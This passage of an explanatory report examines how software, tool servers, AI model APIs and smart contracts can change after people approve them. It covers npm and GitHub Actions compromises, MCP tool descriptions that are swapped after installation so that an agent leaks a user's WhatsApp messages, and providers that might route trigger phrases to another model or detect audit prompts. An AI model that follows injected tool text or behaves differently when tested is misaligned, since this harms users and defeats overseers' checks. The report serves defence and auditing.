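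Aqua Security says the attack was contained at about 20:38 that evening. But the exposure table in VPN Central's *Hackers hijacked Trivy GitHub Actions to steal CI/CD secrets*, which draws on the company's advisory, lists the main action as exposed until about 05:40 the next morning, which would mean the changed code was available for almost 12 hours. SecuriTricks' *Widespread GitHub Actions Tag Compromise Exposes CI/CD Secrets* (2026) reports that over 10,000 workflow files referred to the action. Only those that ran during the attack and used one of the moved tags would have fetched the malicious code.

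Trivy's own team identified the attack. The team had disclosed an earlier break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some that the attacker could still use, which made the attack possible. On 22 March, after the tags were safe again, an attacker used compromised credentials to publish two malicious Trivy images, ready-to-run copies of the program, on the distribution site Docker Hub, according to the advisory text in Fluid Attacks' *Use of software with malware In github.com/aquasecurity/trivy*.

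An attacker had used the same method a year earlier, in March 2025, to move the tags of tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists which files a proposed edit changes. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, warned its firms that over 23,000 projects used the action. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists the tags from v1 to v45.0.7 as affected on 14 and 15 March. According to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*, StepSecurity, the security company that reported the attack, estimated that it began at about 16:00 UTC on 14 March. Seven hours later, most versions led to the malicious code.

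That code wrote passwords and keys into the build logs, which anyone can read if the project is public. SecurityWeek reported that StepSecurity had seen several public projects leaking secrets this way but had seen no evidence that the code sent them anywhere else. The maintainers fixed the action in version 46.0.1, according to CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025). Affected projects still had to replace any secret that had appeared in a log.

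An archived copy of the action's code preserves the tags from before and after the attack. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026) found in *Mutating the "Immutable"* that 346 of these tags moved to a single commit on the same day. Of these, 340 had previously pointed to the same code for at least 148 days. A cautious developer could have watched one of them for months and reasonably concluded that it was stable.

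Rapaport and colleagues also measured how often tags change in general. They compared successive copies of projects in Software Heritage, an archive that repeatedly copies public source code, from February 2016 to October 2025. Tags had changed in 188,713 projects, about 0.4% of the eligible ones with at least one tag. Most of the changes were deletions, which users tend to notice because the installer can't find the version. But in 626,008 cases the tag remained and pointed to a new target, and in 426,595 of those (68%) the files were different. The true numbers are higher, since the archive misses changes that happen between copies.

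Very few of these moves can have been attacks. Maintainers move tags to correct a botched release or tidy a project's history, although Git's documentation advises them to issue a new version number instead. On GitHub Actions, a tag that gives only a major version, such as "v5", is often meant to follow the latest 5.x release, and GitHub has encouraged maintainers to move such tags in some of its guidance. In its security guidance, however, GitHub tells users to refer to other people's actions by commit hash. So a user can take "v5" for a fixed release when the maintainer intends to keep moving it.

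Moving a tag can break a build even when the move is well meant. Nixpkgs, a large collection of build instructions for Linux software, stores a hash of each package's expected source code. Rapaport and colleagues found three packages that could no longer be built from the original source because a moved tag now pointed to files with a different hash. Without the stored hash, the build would have used the new files.

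### When someone else gains the right to publish

Version ranges and movable tags determine how new code reaches a project. Whoever holds the accounts that control the package can supply that code, and those accounts can change hands while the package keeps its name.

Sometimes the original owner hands over control voluntarily. In 2018 the author of event-stream, a popular npm package, no longer used it and gave publishing rights to a volunteer who had offered to maintain it. The volunteer added a new dependency, and a later release of that dependency contained code to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet app. A developer found the code more than a month later while investigating an odd warning message. People who used event-stream had approved its original author's work, and nothing in their projects recorded that someone else was now publishing it.

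In the axios case, according to the maintainer's account in Solar Designer's post, an attacker posing as the founder of a real company invited the maintainer to a convincing online workspace and then to a video meeting. There the maintainer installed what looked like a missing software component. This gave the attacker access to the computer and to the npm account, even though the maintainer had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The developer who responded couldn't shut the attacker out because the stolen account had more rights on GitHub than the developer's own, as Tafani-Dereeper explains, and only npm could end the attack.

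In 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm, a program that spreads by itself, automated this kind of theft. When a developer installed an affected package, the worm searched the computer for credentials and used them to publish altered releases of other packages. CISA's alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (23 September 2025) reported more than 500 compromised packages. A second wave began on 21 November and went undetected until 24 November, according to BeyondMachines, a security news service. It used more than 350 maintainers' accounts, and estimates of affected packages range from 492 to 1,000.

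Users of these packages had approved hundreds of unrelated names, so there was no single supplier whose honesty they could have checked more closely. Most of the maintainers were themselves victims of credential theft, like the operators of Radiant.

Such takeovers continued through 2026. Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* reports that a variant of the worm got into the package keyv and eight related ones on 4 August, after an attacker compromised their maintainer's GitHub account. Ofonagoro's *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet* (2026) reported in August that Amazon had attributed four attacks on npm packages to one North Korean group. OpenAI had tightened its defences after the axios incident but still had to respond to another attack, through the TanStack family of packages. It decided to revoke the certificate that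 identifies its Mac apps as genuine, although it found no sign of misuse.

According to Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026), 1.6% of the organisations using npm packages in its data had used at least one malicious version during 2025. Fast adoption contributes to this. Half of all the organisations studied had used some outside library within a day of its release, when few people could have examined it.

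### Published packages that differ from the public source

An overseer who wants to read a package's code usually goes to the project's public page on GitHub or a similar site. The installer typically gets its files from the registry, where the publisher uploads them separately and can upload code that differs from what is on the public page.

XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, is the best-known case. In February and March 2024, one of its maintainers published two releases whose downloadable archives contained a build script that was missing from the public repository. The script inserted a backdoor into computers that accept remote logins. Tafani-Dereeper notes that the attackers had spent months winning the original maintainer's trust. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while investigating why logins had become about half a second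 slower. By then, the altered archives had been available for about five weeks and had mainly reached test versions of Linux systems.

XZ Utils was a misdescribed target for anyone who read the repository and then approved one of those two releases by its version number. If someone had approved XZ Utils earlier and simply accepted new versions, the code changed after approval. Rereading the repository would have shown them most of that change, but not the script that activated it.

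Axios 1.14.1 also bypassed the project's usual route from source to package. The project published version 1.14.0 from an automated GitHub workflow through npm's trusted publishing, and the registry recorded which workflow had produced it. Version 1.14.1 came straight from the maintainer's account. The missing workflow record and a change to the account's email address were both publicly visible from the moment of release. An installer choosing the newest version within a range had no basis for rejecting a release on those grounds, because the project's 0.x releases still used an older kind of publishing key that involved no workflow.

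Later attackers left fewer such clues. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of one package. All ten had valid provenance, which is a signed record of where and how a package was built. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) described another compromised package with valid provenance. Provenance can reveal that a package was built outside the project's workflow, but if an attacker controls that workflow, a harmful package will have an accurate record.

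### How many builds rely on movable names

Estimates of how many workflows depend on movable tags vary with what researchers count. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) examined 382 workflow files and found that 93.7% used a tag for at least one action and 6.3% used a commit hash for at least one. Python projects used hashes least, at 2.7%.

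Rostami Mazrae, Decan and colleagues (2026) report a much more encouraging figure in *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows*. They followed the workflow files of more than 49,000 projects up to August 2025 and found that nearly half of the edits in which automated tools updated an action's version used commit hashes. But they counted edits, and they warn that a small group of frequently updated workflows could account for the result. This is likely because a file that identifies an action by its hash needs an edit for every new release, while one that says "v5" can go without an edit for years because the maintainer moves the tag.

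Datadog's figures, which run to January 2026, are closer to those from the 382 workflows. They count organisations, and every organisation in the data that used GitHub Actions used at least one action from GitHub's public marketplace. Only 4% referred to all their marketplace actions by hash, and 71% never used a hash for any action. These organisations all use Datadog's products and may not be typical, but companies that pay for security monitoring are probably more careful than average. About 2% were still running a previously compromised action without a hash (tj-actions/changed-files or one of two others), so anyone who regained control of its tags could change the code in their next build.

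## How remote services and AI agents' tools change after approval

An overseer can download a package, read it and record its hash before approving it. The overseer cannot do this with a remote service, because its code stays on the operator's computers. The caller has only the service's address, the operator's description of it and its replies. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, Bind should return the code that handles the request, but the overseer cannot compute it. The operator can replace that code without changing the address or the description, and no public log records the change. The operator can also run different code for different callers, so an agent may get different results from those the overseer saw in testing.

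### The script at polyfill.io

A web page can load a script from someone else's server by giving the script's address. Each visitor's browser runs whatever the server sends at that moment as part of the page. The page's owner approves the address once, and every later visit relies on that approval. Because the browser receives the code, a hosted script is easier to inspect than most remote services, but inspection didn't help much in the polyfill.io case.

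Polyfill.io supplied scripts that made newer web features work in old browsers. In February 2024 a company called Funnull bought its domain name and the project's GitHub account. Andrew Betts, who had created the project, urged website owners to remove the script, but many didn't. On 25 June the security company Sansec reported that the service, which more than 100,000 websites used, was now sending code that redirected some visitors on phones to a betting site.

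The added code ran only on certain phones at certain hours, and not for visitors who appeared to be a site's administrators. An owner who checked the script from an office computer would probably have found nothing wrong. Browsers can compare a script with a hash recorded by the page's owner, but polyfill.io adapted its scripts to each visitor's browser, so there was no single correct hash. Within days the domain's registrar suspended it, and the network provider Cloudflare began replacing links to polyfill.io with links to its own copy of the scripts. Owners could also delete the line in their pages that loaded the script.

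### What passes between an agent and a tool server

AI agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for messages between an AI application and the programs that offer it tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. The MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in its release post for the current version, dated 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

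The AI application contains a client, which handles the messages. At the other end is a tool server, which may be a program on the user's own computer or a service elsewhere. Suppose that the assistant from the deposit example also sends email for its owner. One email takes these steps:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool, with its name, a description and the format of the inputs.
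3. The application passes the definitions to the AI model. The model picks the email tool because of its description and fills in the recipient, the subject and the text.
4. The application may ask the user to confirm. The client then sends the tool's name and the inputs to the server.
5. The server runs its own code and returns a result, such as "sent".

The code that sends the email doesn't appear in any of these messages. Three things can therefore change separately:

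| What can change | Where it is | What the user has typically approved |
|---|---|---|
| The tool definition | on the server, which sends it on request | the tool's name, perhaps with its description |
| The command that starts a local server | in a settings file on the user's computer | the command, when adding the server |
| The server's own code | on the user's computer or the operator's | nothing |

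The protocol doesn't specify how to ask for approval, so what the user approves depends on the application. Many applications ask once when the user adds a server and may ask again before individual calls. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) explain in *ETDI* why a tool can later change without new approval. The operator can rewrite the tool's code while keeping its name. Clients often tie the approval to that name or to the current session, and they typically don't fetch the full definition again before each use to check for changes.

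Changing a tool's definition can do harm even if the code behind it stays the same, because the model treats the description partly as instructions. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the protocol, point out that text in a description, or in the notes inside an input format, can steer an agent in this way. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a client to a trusted server for WhatsApp messages and to a second, malicious server. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it later. The new description led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages, although nobody had tampered with the WhatsApp server. This demonstration is the only example of a server changing after installation among the real-world problems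 that the guidance lists.

### Change notices and renewed consent

*Tools* (2025), part of the previous version of the Model Context Protocol specification, says that a server that supports change notices "should" send one when its list of tools changes. In specifications of this kind, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. The notice covers tools that the server has added, removed or modified, according to documentation for one of the protocol's software kits.

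The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol changed how clients learn of new tool definitions. According to its list of changes, a client now receives notices only if it has opened a channel for them and asked for that type. Every tool list must also come with a lifetime. In an example from the documentation, the client can reuse its copy of the list for five minutes and then has to fetch a new one, but if a change notice arrives earlier, it discards the copy at once. The lifetime is only a hint about when to check again, so the server's operator can still change a tool after one minute.

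The same version abolished sessions, so a server is no longer allowed to vary its list of tools between connections. But under the draft Model Context Protocol page on tools, the list may still depend on the requesting account's permissions. An overseer who inspects a server through an administrator's account may therefore see different tools from those the agent gets. Any request can now also go to any of the operator's machines, so during a gradual upgrade, a client could fetch its list from a machine running the old code and have its next call handled by one running the new code.

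All of these rules are about keeping the client's copy of the list up to date. Neither the 2025 page nor the later draft requires the client to ask the user again after a definition changes, and the list of changes for July 2026 doesn't add such a requirement. Both pages recommend that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients show the inputs before sending them. A user who follows that advice sees the recipient and text of every email, but not that the tool has changed since yesterday. The NSA quotes the project's own documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." According to the NSA, a server that a user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without fresh approval, whether or not the operator means well.

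Change notices also have gaps. A dishonest operator has no reason to send one, and some clients may ignore them. In *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, users complain that the editor didn't act on notices during a session, which would leave the agent with old definitions while the server ran new code. The largest gap is that notices only cover changes to the list of tools. If the operator rewrites the code but leaves every definition alone, no notice is due, even from an honest operator. Bhatt and colleagues propose signed, versioned definitions that could include a hash of the server's interface description, but the operator can also change the code without changing that interface.

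### Cursor and the name of an entry

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, can start MCP servers on a developer's computer. A project's settings file lists each server's name, command and command arguments. Teams often keep this file in a shared repository with their code, so anyone who can edit the repository can edit these entries.

*CVE-2025-54136*, a disclosure by the security company Check Point (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), describes how the editor Cursor handled changes to an approved entry. Cursor asked the developer for approval the first time an entry appeared, but tied that approval only to the entry's name. If a colleague, or an intruder with a colleague's access, later put a different command under the same name, Cursor ran the new command without asking. It did so every time the developer opened the project, so a single approval could give someone else lasting access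 to the computer.

This was the simplest kind of changed target. The new command was in a file on the developer's own computer, so Cursor could have detected the change by comparing the command's text with the approved version.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't specifically mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request. This strict rule will sometimes interrupt developers over harmless changes, but those are hard to identify automatically.

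The fix covers only the entry. If the command names an npm package without a version, the installer can still fetch a new release while the entry stays the same.

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025 a developer unconnected with Postmark published postmark-mcp, an npm package that imitated Postmark's own library and let AI agents send email through the service. Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

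Users had approved a tool that sent email, and it still did so after the new release. The added line, which copied emails, did not change the tool's name, description or input format. A confirmation prompt would have shown the correct recipient and text, the email would have arrived, and the agent would have received the usual result. An overseer could have found the copying only by reading the new release or by watching what the server sent over the network.

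The published dates suggest that the Postmark-MCP package turned malicious soon after its first upload, although accounts of the case tend to describe a developer who patiently built up trust. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. If that is right, the harmless versions were the newest available for only about two days. The code changed after users had approved it, and those who believed that the package came from Postmark had also approved a misdescribed target from the beginning.

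The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads. That total includes the harmless versions, and not everyone who downloaded the package necessarily sent email with it, so Koi's claim that thousands of emails were stolen is hard to check. OSV, a public database of vulnerable software, added its entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September, nine days after the changed release. The developer then deleted the package from npm, which stopped new installations but left existing copies running. Users had to remove those copies themselves and replace any password or key that had been sent by email.

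Because postmark-mcp ran on users' own computers, each change came with a new version number and files that Koi could examine. If the same developer had offered the tool as a remote server, the extra line would have taken effect for every user at once without a download, and outsiders would have had no files to compare. Local servers are still no safer than the registry they come from, and the method used to take over npm packages in 2026 could be used against any tool server published there.

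### AI models behind an interface

Most applications don't run their AI model themselves. They send text and a model name to a provider's address and receive a reply. The model is another remote target that can change while its name stays the same, and it may be the model that steers the agent or even the one that acts as overseer.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to this in 2023, when they gave the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The study showed what could happen to people who had asked simply for "GPT-4", a name that OpenAI moved from one dated version to the next, much as a maintainer moves the tag "v5". It didn't catch a provider changing a model in secret, because these were openly different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log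 Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025).

Providers now typically offer fixed versions, but users have no practical way to verify that a version stays fixed. Providers may compress a model to save money, train it further or change the software that runs it. In 2025, the system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of every user's text) of the Grok model on the social network X changed in three incidents. Its maker, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In the same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded its Claude models' replies for weeks before anyone identified the faults. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Asking for an exact version would not have helped in either case, because system prompts and infrastructure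 are separate from the model that the version identifies.

### How a test compares two models

A user who sees only a remote model's replies can't compare file hashes to check whether the model has changed. Comparing single replies is unreliable because most services pick each word partly at random, so an unchanged model can answer the same question differently every time. A test therefore has to compare two collections of replies and judge whether they differ by more than chance.

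Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test. One collection comes from a reference P, which can be a copy of the model that the tester runs or the same service at an earlier date. The other comes from the service Q as it is now. For any two replies to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character. Let S(P, P) be the average count for two replies from the reference, S(Q, Q) for two from the service, and S(P, Q) for one of each. The test then calculates

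D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 S(P, Q).

If P and Q are the same model, two replies from the same collection are about as similar as two from different collections, so D is close to zero. If two reference replies match at 20 positions on average, two service replies at 22, and a mixed pair at only 15, D is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15) = 12. To judge whether 12 is large, the tester can shuffle all the replies into two random groups, recalculate D, and repeat this many times. If random groups almost never produce a D that large, the two models probably differ.

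In simulations, Gao and colleagues tested models with 25 prompts that asked for a continuation of a Wikipedia passage, collecting an average of ten replies to each. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed model, or one altered to leave a hidden statistical mark in its text. The test detected every replacement of one model with an unrelated one, but only about 75% of swaps between some pairs of models in Meta's Llama family.

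Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes these models, so they could run the originals for comparison. Eleven of the 31 services gave replies that differed from the originals, some by more than an entirely different model's would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, a provider that passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this in the paper and explain that no provider saw the results before publication.

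### Cheaper tests and what they found

A single audit can't protect a standing approval, because the model may change the next day. In a 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues made repeated testing affordable by using the probabilities behind a model's reply. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and some services report the highest of these. The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the probabilities. These fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the test compares averages over many requests. It could detect the change from one small step of further training. Testing hourly for a year would cost about 14 cents, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

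Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 services hourly for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per service per year. Thirty-four of these affected models whose files are public, which users might have expected to be the most stable. The threshold for reporting a change was high, so smaller ones probably went uncounted. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. The researchers contacted four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

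Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway reported token probabilities, so their 2026 paper uses only the text of replies. At the lowest setting for randomness, a model nearly always gives its most probable token, so a small change to the model usually leaves the reply the same. But for some prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied, and a tiny change is enough to break the tie. They prove that as randomness approaches zero, the signal of a small change disappears for prompts with one clearly most probable token, but grows without limit for tied prompts under almost any change. To find tied prompts, they send random inputs three times each and keep those that get differing replies. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests, and they tried it on 131 services.

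Detecting a difference doesn't show what changed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how well one test distinguishes a replaced model from the same model running with different settings. On its scale, 1 means complete replacement.

| What the provider changed | Average score | How often the test raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness, slightly | 0.04 | 8% |
| Randomness, greatly | 0.11 | 30% |
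| Amount of reasoning before the reply | 0.14 | 61% |
| Randomness removed entirely | 0.30 | 60% |
| The model itself | 0.53 | 78% |

The test distinguishes a replaced model from a slight change in randomness quite well, but it missed about a fifth of the replacements. It also raised an alarm in most cases where the same model reasoned more or less than before. That is a false alarm for a customer who suspects fraud, but an overseer who approved an agent because of how carefully it reasoned would want to know about the change.

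### Inputs that a test never tries

These tests were designed mainly to find changes that affect replies in general. A provider that wants to hide a change can make one that is harder to find. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that saves money by sending a small, random share of requests to a cheaper model, which leaves most replies untouched. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds the possibility that a provider recognises test questions and uses the genuine model only for those. A single letter "x" sent every hour would be easy to recognise. For this reason, Zhu, Ye and colleagues avoid conspicuous patterns in their queries in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025).

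Even if the provider can't recognise a test, the result covers only the prompts that the tester chose. Gao and colleagues state the hypothesis of no change as

π(x) P(y | x) = π(x) Q(y | x),

where π(x) is the probability that the tester sends prompt x, and P(y | x) and Q(y | x) are the probabilities that the reference and the service answer it with y. For a prompt that the tester never sends, π(x) is zero. Both sides are then zero, however differently the service behaves.

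Random sampling doesn't solve this if the affected requests are rare. Suppose a service behaves differently on one ordinary request in 100,000. A tester who sends 250 different requests has a 99.75% chance of including none of the affected ones, and would need to send about 300,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Someone who plants the behaviour can also tie it to a phrase that no tester would think of.

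However, training usually alters a model everywhere, not only where the trainer intended. When Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code, their test detected the change in how it continued Wikipedia passages. A single training step also shifted the probabilities for what comes after the letter "x". So if a provider trained a model to misbehave on rare inputs, a sensitive test might well detect a change, although it couldn't show what had changed.

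A provider can also keep the original model and add a filter that sends requests containing a certain phrase to a different one. If none of the tester's prompts contain the phrase, every reply comes from the original model, and neither more samples nor a more sensitive statistic can reveal the filter. Ruling out such a filter requires evidence of what the provider's machines are running, such as attestation, a signed report from the hardware. Replies are even weaker evidence for tool servers, whose code can act in ways that don't show in the results. Users of postmark-mcp, for example, could have compared every reply from version 1.0.16 with those from 1.0.15 and found no difference.

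## What an overseer sees before approving

An overseer can rarely watch a target's code run, so most approvals depend on indirect evidence. Before approving the deposit of 100 tokens, the overseer might have the contract's address, source code from a website, a security firm's audit report, a simulated run, the operator's description of the service and a confirmation screen. The overseer can infer too much from any of these, even when it is accurate.

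| Evidence | What it establishes | What the overseer tends to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Address or name | where the request will go | whose code will handle it, and what that code does |
| Published source code | what a program built from that text would do | that this program is running at the address |
| Audit report | what reviewers found in the listed files, in one version | that the service now in use is safe |
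| Simulated run | what the request would do in one state of the world | that it will do the same when it runs for real |
| Tool description | what the provider claims | what the tool does |
| Approval screen | what the software behind the screen displayed | what the request contains |

### Addresses, source code and audits

A request that names address P will go to P, but the overseer can't tell from the address what code will handle it. If P is a proxy, that code may or may not be able to change. *Why Is My Transaction Risky?* (2025) found that 74.82% of the contracts deployed for trading NFTs (unique digital collectibles) were minimal proxies, which forward every call to one fixed contract and can't be upgraded. An overseer who rejected every proxy would reject many targets that are no more changeable than an ordinary contract.

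Block explorers label source code "verified" after checking that it compiles to the code at the contract's address. This rules out source code that misdescribes that one contract, but for an upgradeable proxy, the label covers only the forwarding code.

An audit report covers a particular version. In May 2025, OpenZeppelin (2025) spent five days auditing new Polygon blockchain code for USDT, a token whose value follows the US dollar. The report covers only two files at one commit. It lists 12 issues, none above low severity, and the developers had resolved three. The new code was meant to replace a version already in use, so anyone who used USDT on Polygon that week was running code that this audit didn't cover. Any later edit, even a fix for one of the 12 issues, would create a new commit outside the audit's scope.

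An overseer can use the commit hash in such a report to compile that exact version and compare the result with the code at the address. Even if the two match, the comparison doesn't cover the contract's stored data, which played a part in the loss at EFVault.

### One run in one state

A simulation runs the request on a copy of the blockchain and shows the overseer the result at check time, but the tokens' owner gets the result at use time. The two results are guaranteed to match only if nothing the simulation read has changed in between.

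*An Empirical Study of Undisclosed Charges in Hook-Based Decentralized Exchanges* (2026) replays past transactions, which requires the contract's code, the data stored before the transaction, block details such as the time, and the signed request. Of these inputs, only the signed request is certain to be the same an hour after the overseer simulates the deposit.

A simulation also covers only the steps that someone thought to include. Simulating the deposit alone shows that the depositor's balance rises by 100, but doesn't test withdrawals. Suppose that at noon an overseer simulates a deposit followed by a withdrawal, and all 100 tokens come back. At 12:30 the operator adds a 5% withdrawal fee. The deposit goes through at one o'clock exactly as simulated, but the depositor can now withdraw only 95 tokens.

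Symbolic execution, which the study of undisclosed charges also uses, is broader because one analysis can cover many states, including ones with a withdrawal fee. It treats unknown values, such as the contract's stored data or the replies of other contracts, as variables and follows the paths the program could take for different values. But it still starts from particular code, so for a proxy the tool first has to look up the current implementation, and an upgrade makes its findings out of date.

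### The Bybit theft

People tend to treat an approval screen as if it were the request itself. This contributed to the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, from the exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion, Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* at $1.46 billion, and *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), written for the security company NCC Group, at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether.

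Bybit held the ether in a cold wallet, one kept offline for safety. The wallet was a smart contract designed by Safe, with a proxy and an implementation, and at least three authorised people had to sign each transaction. According to Bybit's first incident update (2025), the exchange was making a scheduled transfer to its hot wallet, which is kept online.

Bybit's signers used Safe's website to prepare and review transactions. Attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and altered the script that the website sent to browsers. The script worked normally for other customers, but it showed Bybit's signers the transfer they expected while sending a different request to their devices for signing. That request replaced the wallet's implementation with a contract that the attackers controlled.

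The request had already changed when the signers approved it, but the display did not show them the change. Their signatures were valid for the request that ran, so a system that only tied each signature to its request would not have prevented the theft.

The action the signers approved itself changed the target, by replacing the wallet's implementation with the attackers' code. The rule requiring several signatures was part of the code that was replaced, so the attackers could then empty the wallet without asking anyone to sign again. The wallet's address never changed. Mistakenly approving an ordinary transfer would have cost Bybit the amount of that transfer, but this approval gave away everything in the wallet and the signers' power to refuse later requests.

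The signers also had hardware devices, which hold a person's key and have their own screens. Communications of the ACM cites Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, as saying that the signers approved the request without checking its full details on the device. Rivas and colleagues also criticise this "blind signing", but when they reconstructed what the devices could have shown, they found the true and false requests easy to confuse. The important part appeared as encoded data, and even decoding it would have produced the name of an ordinary token transfer. One field did mark the request as an unusual type, which runs another contract's code inside the wallet, but Bybit had signed a genuine request of that type on 14 January. It seems unfair to put most of the blame on the signers, since they would have needed to know what code was at an unfamiliar address to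 recognise the false request.

Simulating the request on a separate computer could have helped here, because the request already contained the harmful change. The simulation would have shown that the wallet's implementation address was about to change.

Reading Safe's published code would not have helped, because the browsers had received different code. A week after the theft, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts or in its website's source code. Bybit's automated system for inspecting suspicious withdrawals didn't stop the theft either. The signed request moved no money, so there was no unusual withdrawal to flag until the attackers controlled the wallet.

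Safe's team rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that Safe's server now rejects a proposed transaction if the signature belongs to a different transaction. In *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, Trail of Bits recommends that signers also compute the request's hash on a separate, secure computer and compare it with the one on the hardware device. It also recommends that wallets either refuse to run other contracts' code or accept a signature only for one specific implementation. Trail of Bits admits that its account of Bybit's internal procedures is partly guesswork, but its advice doesn't depend on those details.

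### Hidden proxies and the USPD loss

On 15 July 2025, five months after the Bybit theft, the smart contract analysis company Dedaub disclosed attacks in which users' requests were genuine but a block explorer showed the wrong code. *The CPIMP Attack* (Smaragdakis, 2025) describes how an attacker took control of new proxies after their owners deployed them but before the owners configured them. Each affected proxy then sent its calls to a hidden contract, which normally passed them on to the owners' chosen implementation. The owners' configuration appeared to succeed, and their services kept working for weeks.

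Most of the usual checks gave reassuring results:

- The explorer Etherscan displayed the expected implementation, because it read a stored address that the proxy wasn't using. This resembles the 319 mismatches that Wang and colleagues counted.
- An audit of that implementation could be entirely correct, since most calls did reach it.
- A test transaction succeeded and returned the right result.
- An upgrade to a new implementation also appeared to work, but the hidden contract stayed in place.

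The hidden contract did appear in the transaction's trace, the step-by-step record of which contracts ran. An ordinary proxy passes a call on once, but these traces showed the call being passed on twice. *TraceLLM* (2025), a system for investigating attacks, finds a proxy's implementation by tracing a controlled run, so it doesn't need a standard storage position or published source code. Tracing is better evidence than an explorer's label, but a trace shows only the path one call took. The hidden contracts could behave differently depending on the function and the caller, so a clean trace of a deposit wouldn't have ruled out trouble with a withdrawal. Halborn notes that few users analyse transactions this closely, especially when they succeed.

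Dedaub learned of the problem on 8 July from David Benchimol of the security company Venn. Over the next 36 hours, it worked with SEAL 911, a group that coordinates emergency responses, to trace the affected projects and find people who could repair them. Grech (2026), in *The CPIMP Backdoor*, puts the number of affected projects in the dozens. The rescuers made most repairs at about the same time, because a single visible repair could have prompted the attacker to strike elsewhere. They saved most of the money at risk, which Smaragdakis puts at no less than tens of millions of dollars. Etherscan marked the contracts identified in the investigation and planned to correct its lookup.

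In December 2025, the same kind of attack succeeded against US Permissionless Dollar (USPD), a token meant to hold the value of a dollar. The attacker had inserted a hidden contract months earlier and waited while more money came in. The contract passed users' calls on to USPD's audited code, and block explorers showed that code as the implementation, according to Behnke. Rekt's *USPD* notes that the auditors had checked the real logic. The attacker then used the hidden control to create about 98 million USPD and took roughly $1 million, presumably because the market didn't have enough money to buy more of the new tokens.

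For someone who bought USPD in October, the token's contract was already misdescribed. Comparing hashes of the proxy's forwarding code and the audited implementation in October and December would not have exposed this, because both could stay the same and the comparison omitted the contract between them.

Halborn concludes that an audit of the implementation can't find this fault and that developers should deploy and configure a proxy in a single transaction, which removes the interval between the two steps. This protects new proxies but doesn't help an overseer determine whether an older one has a hidden contract behind it.

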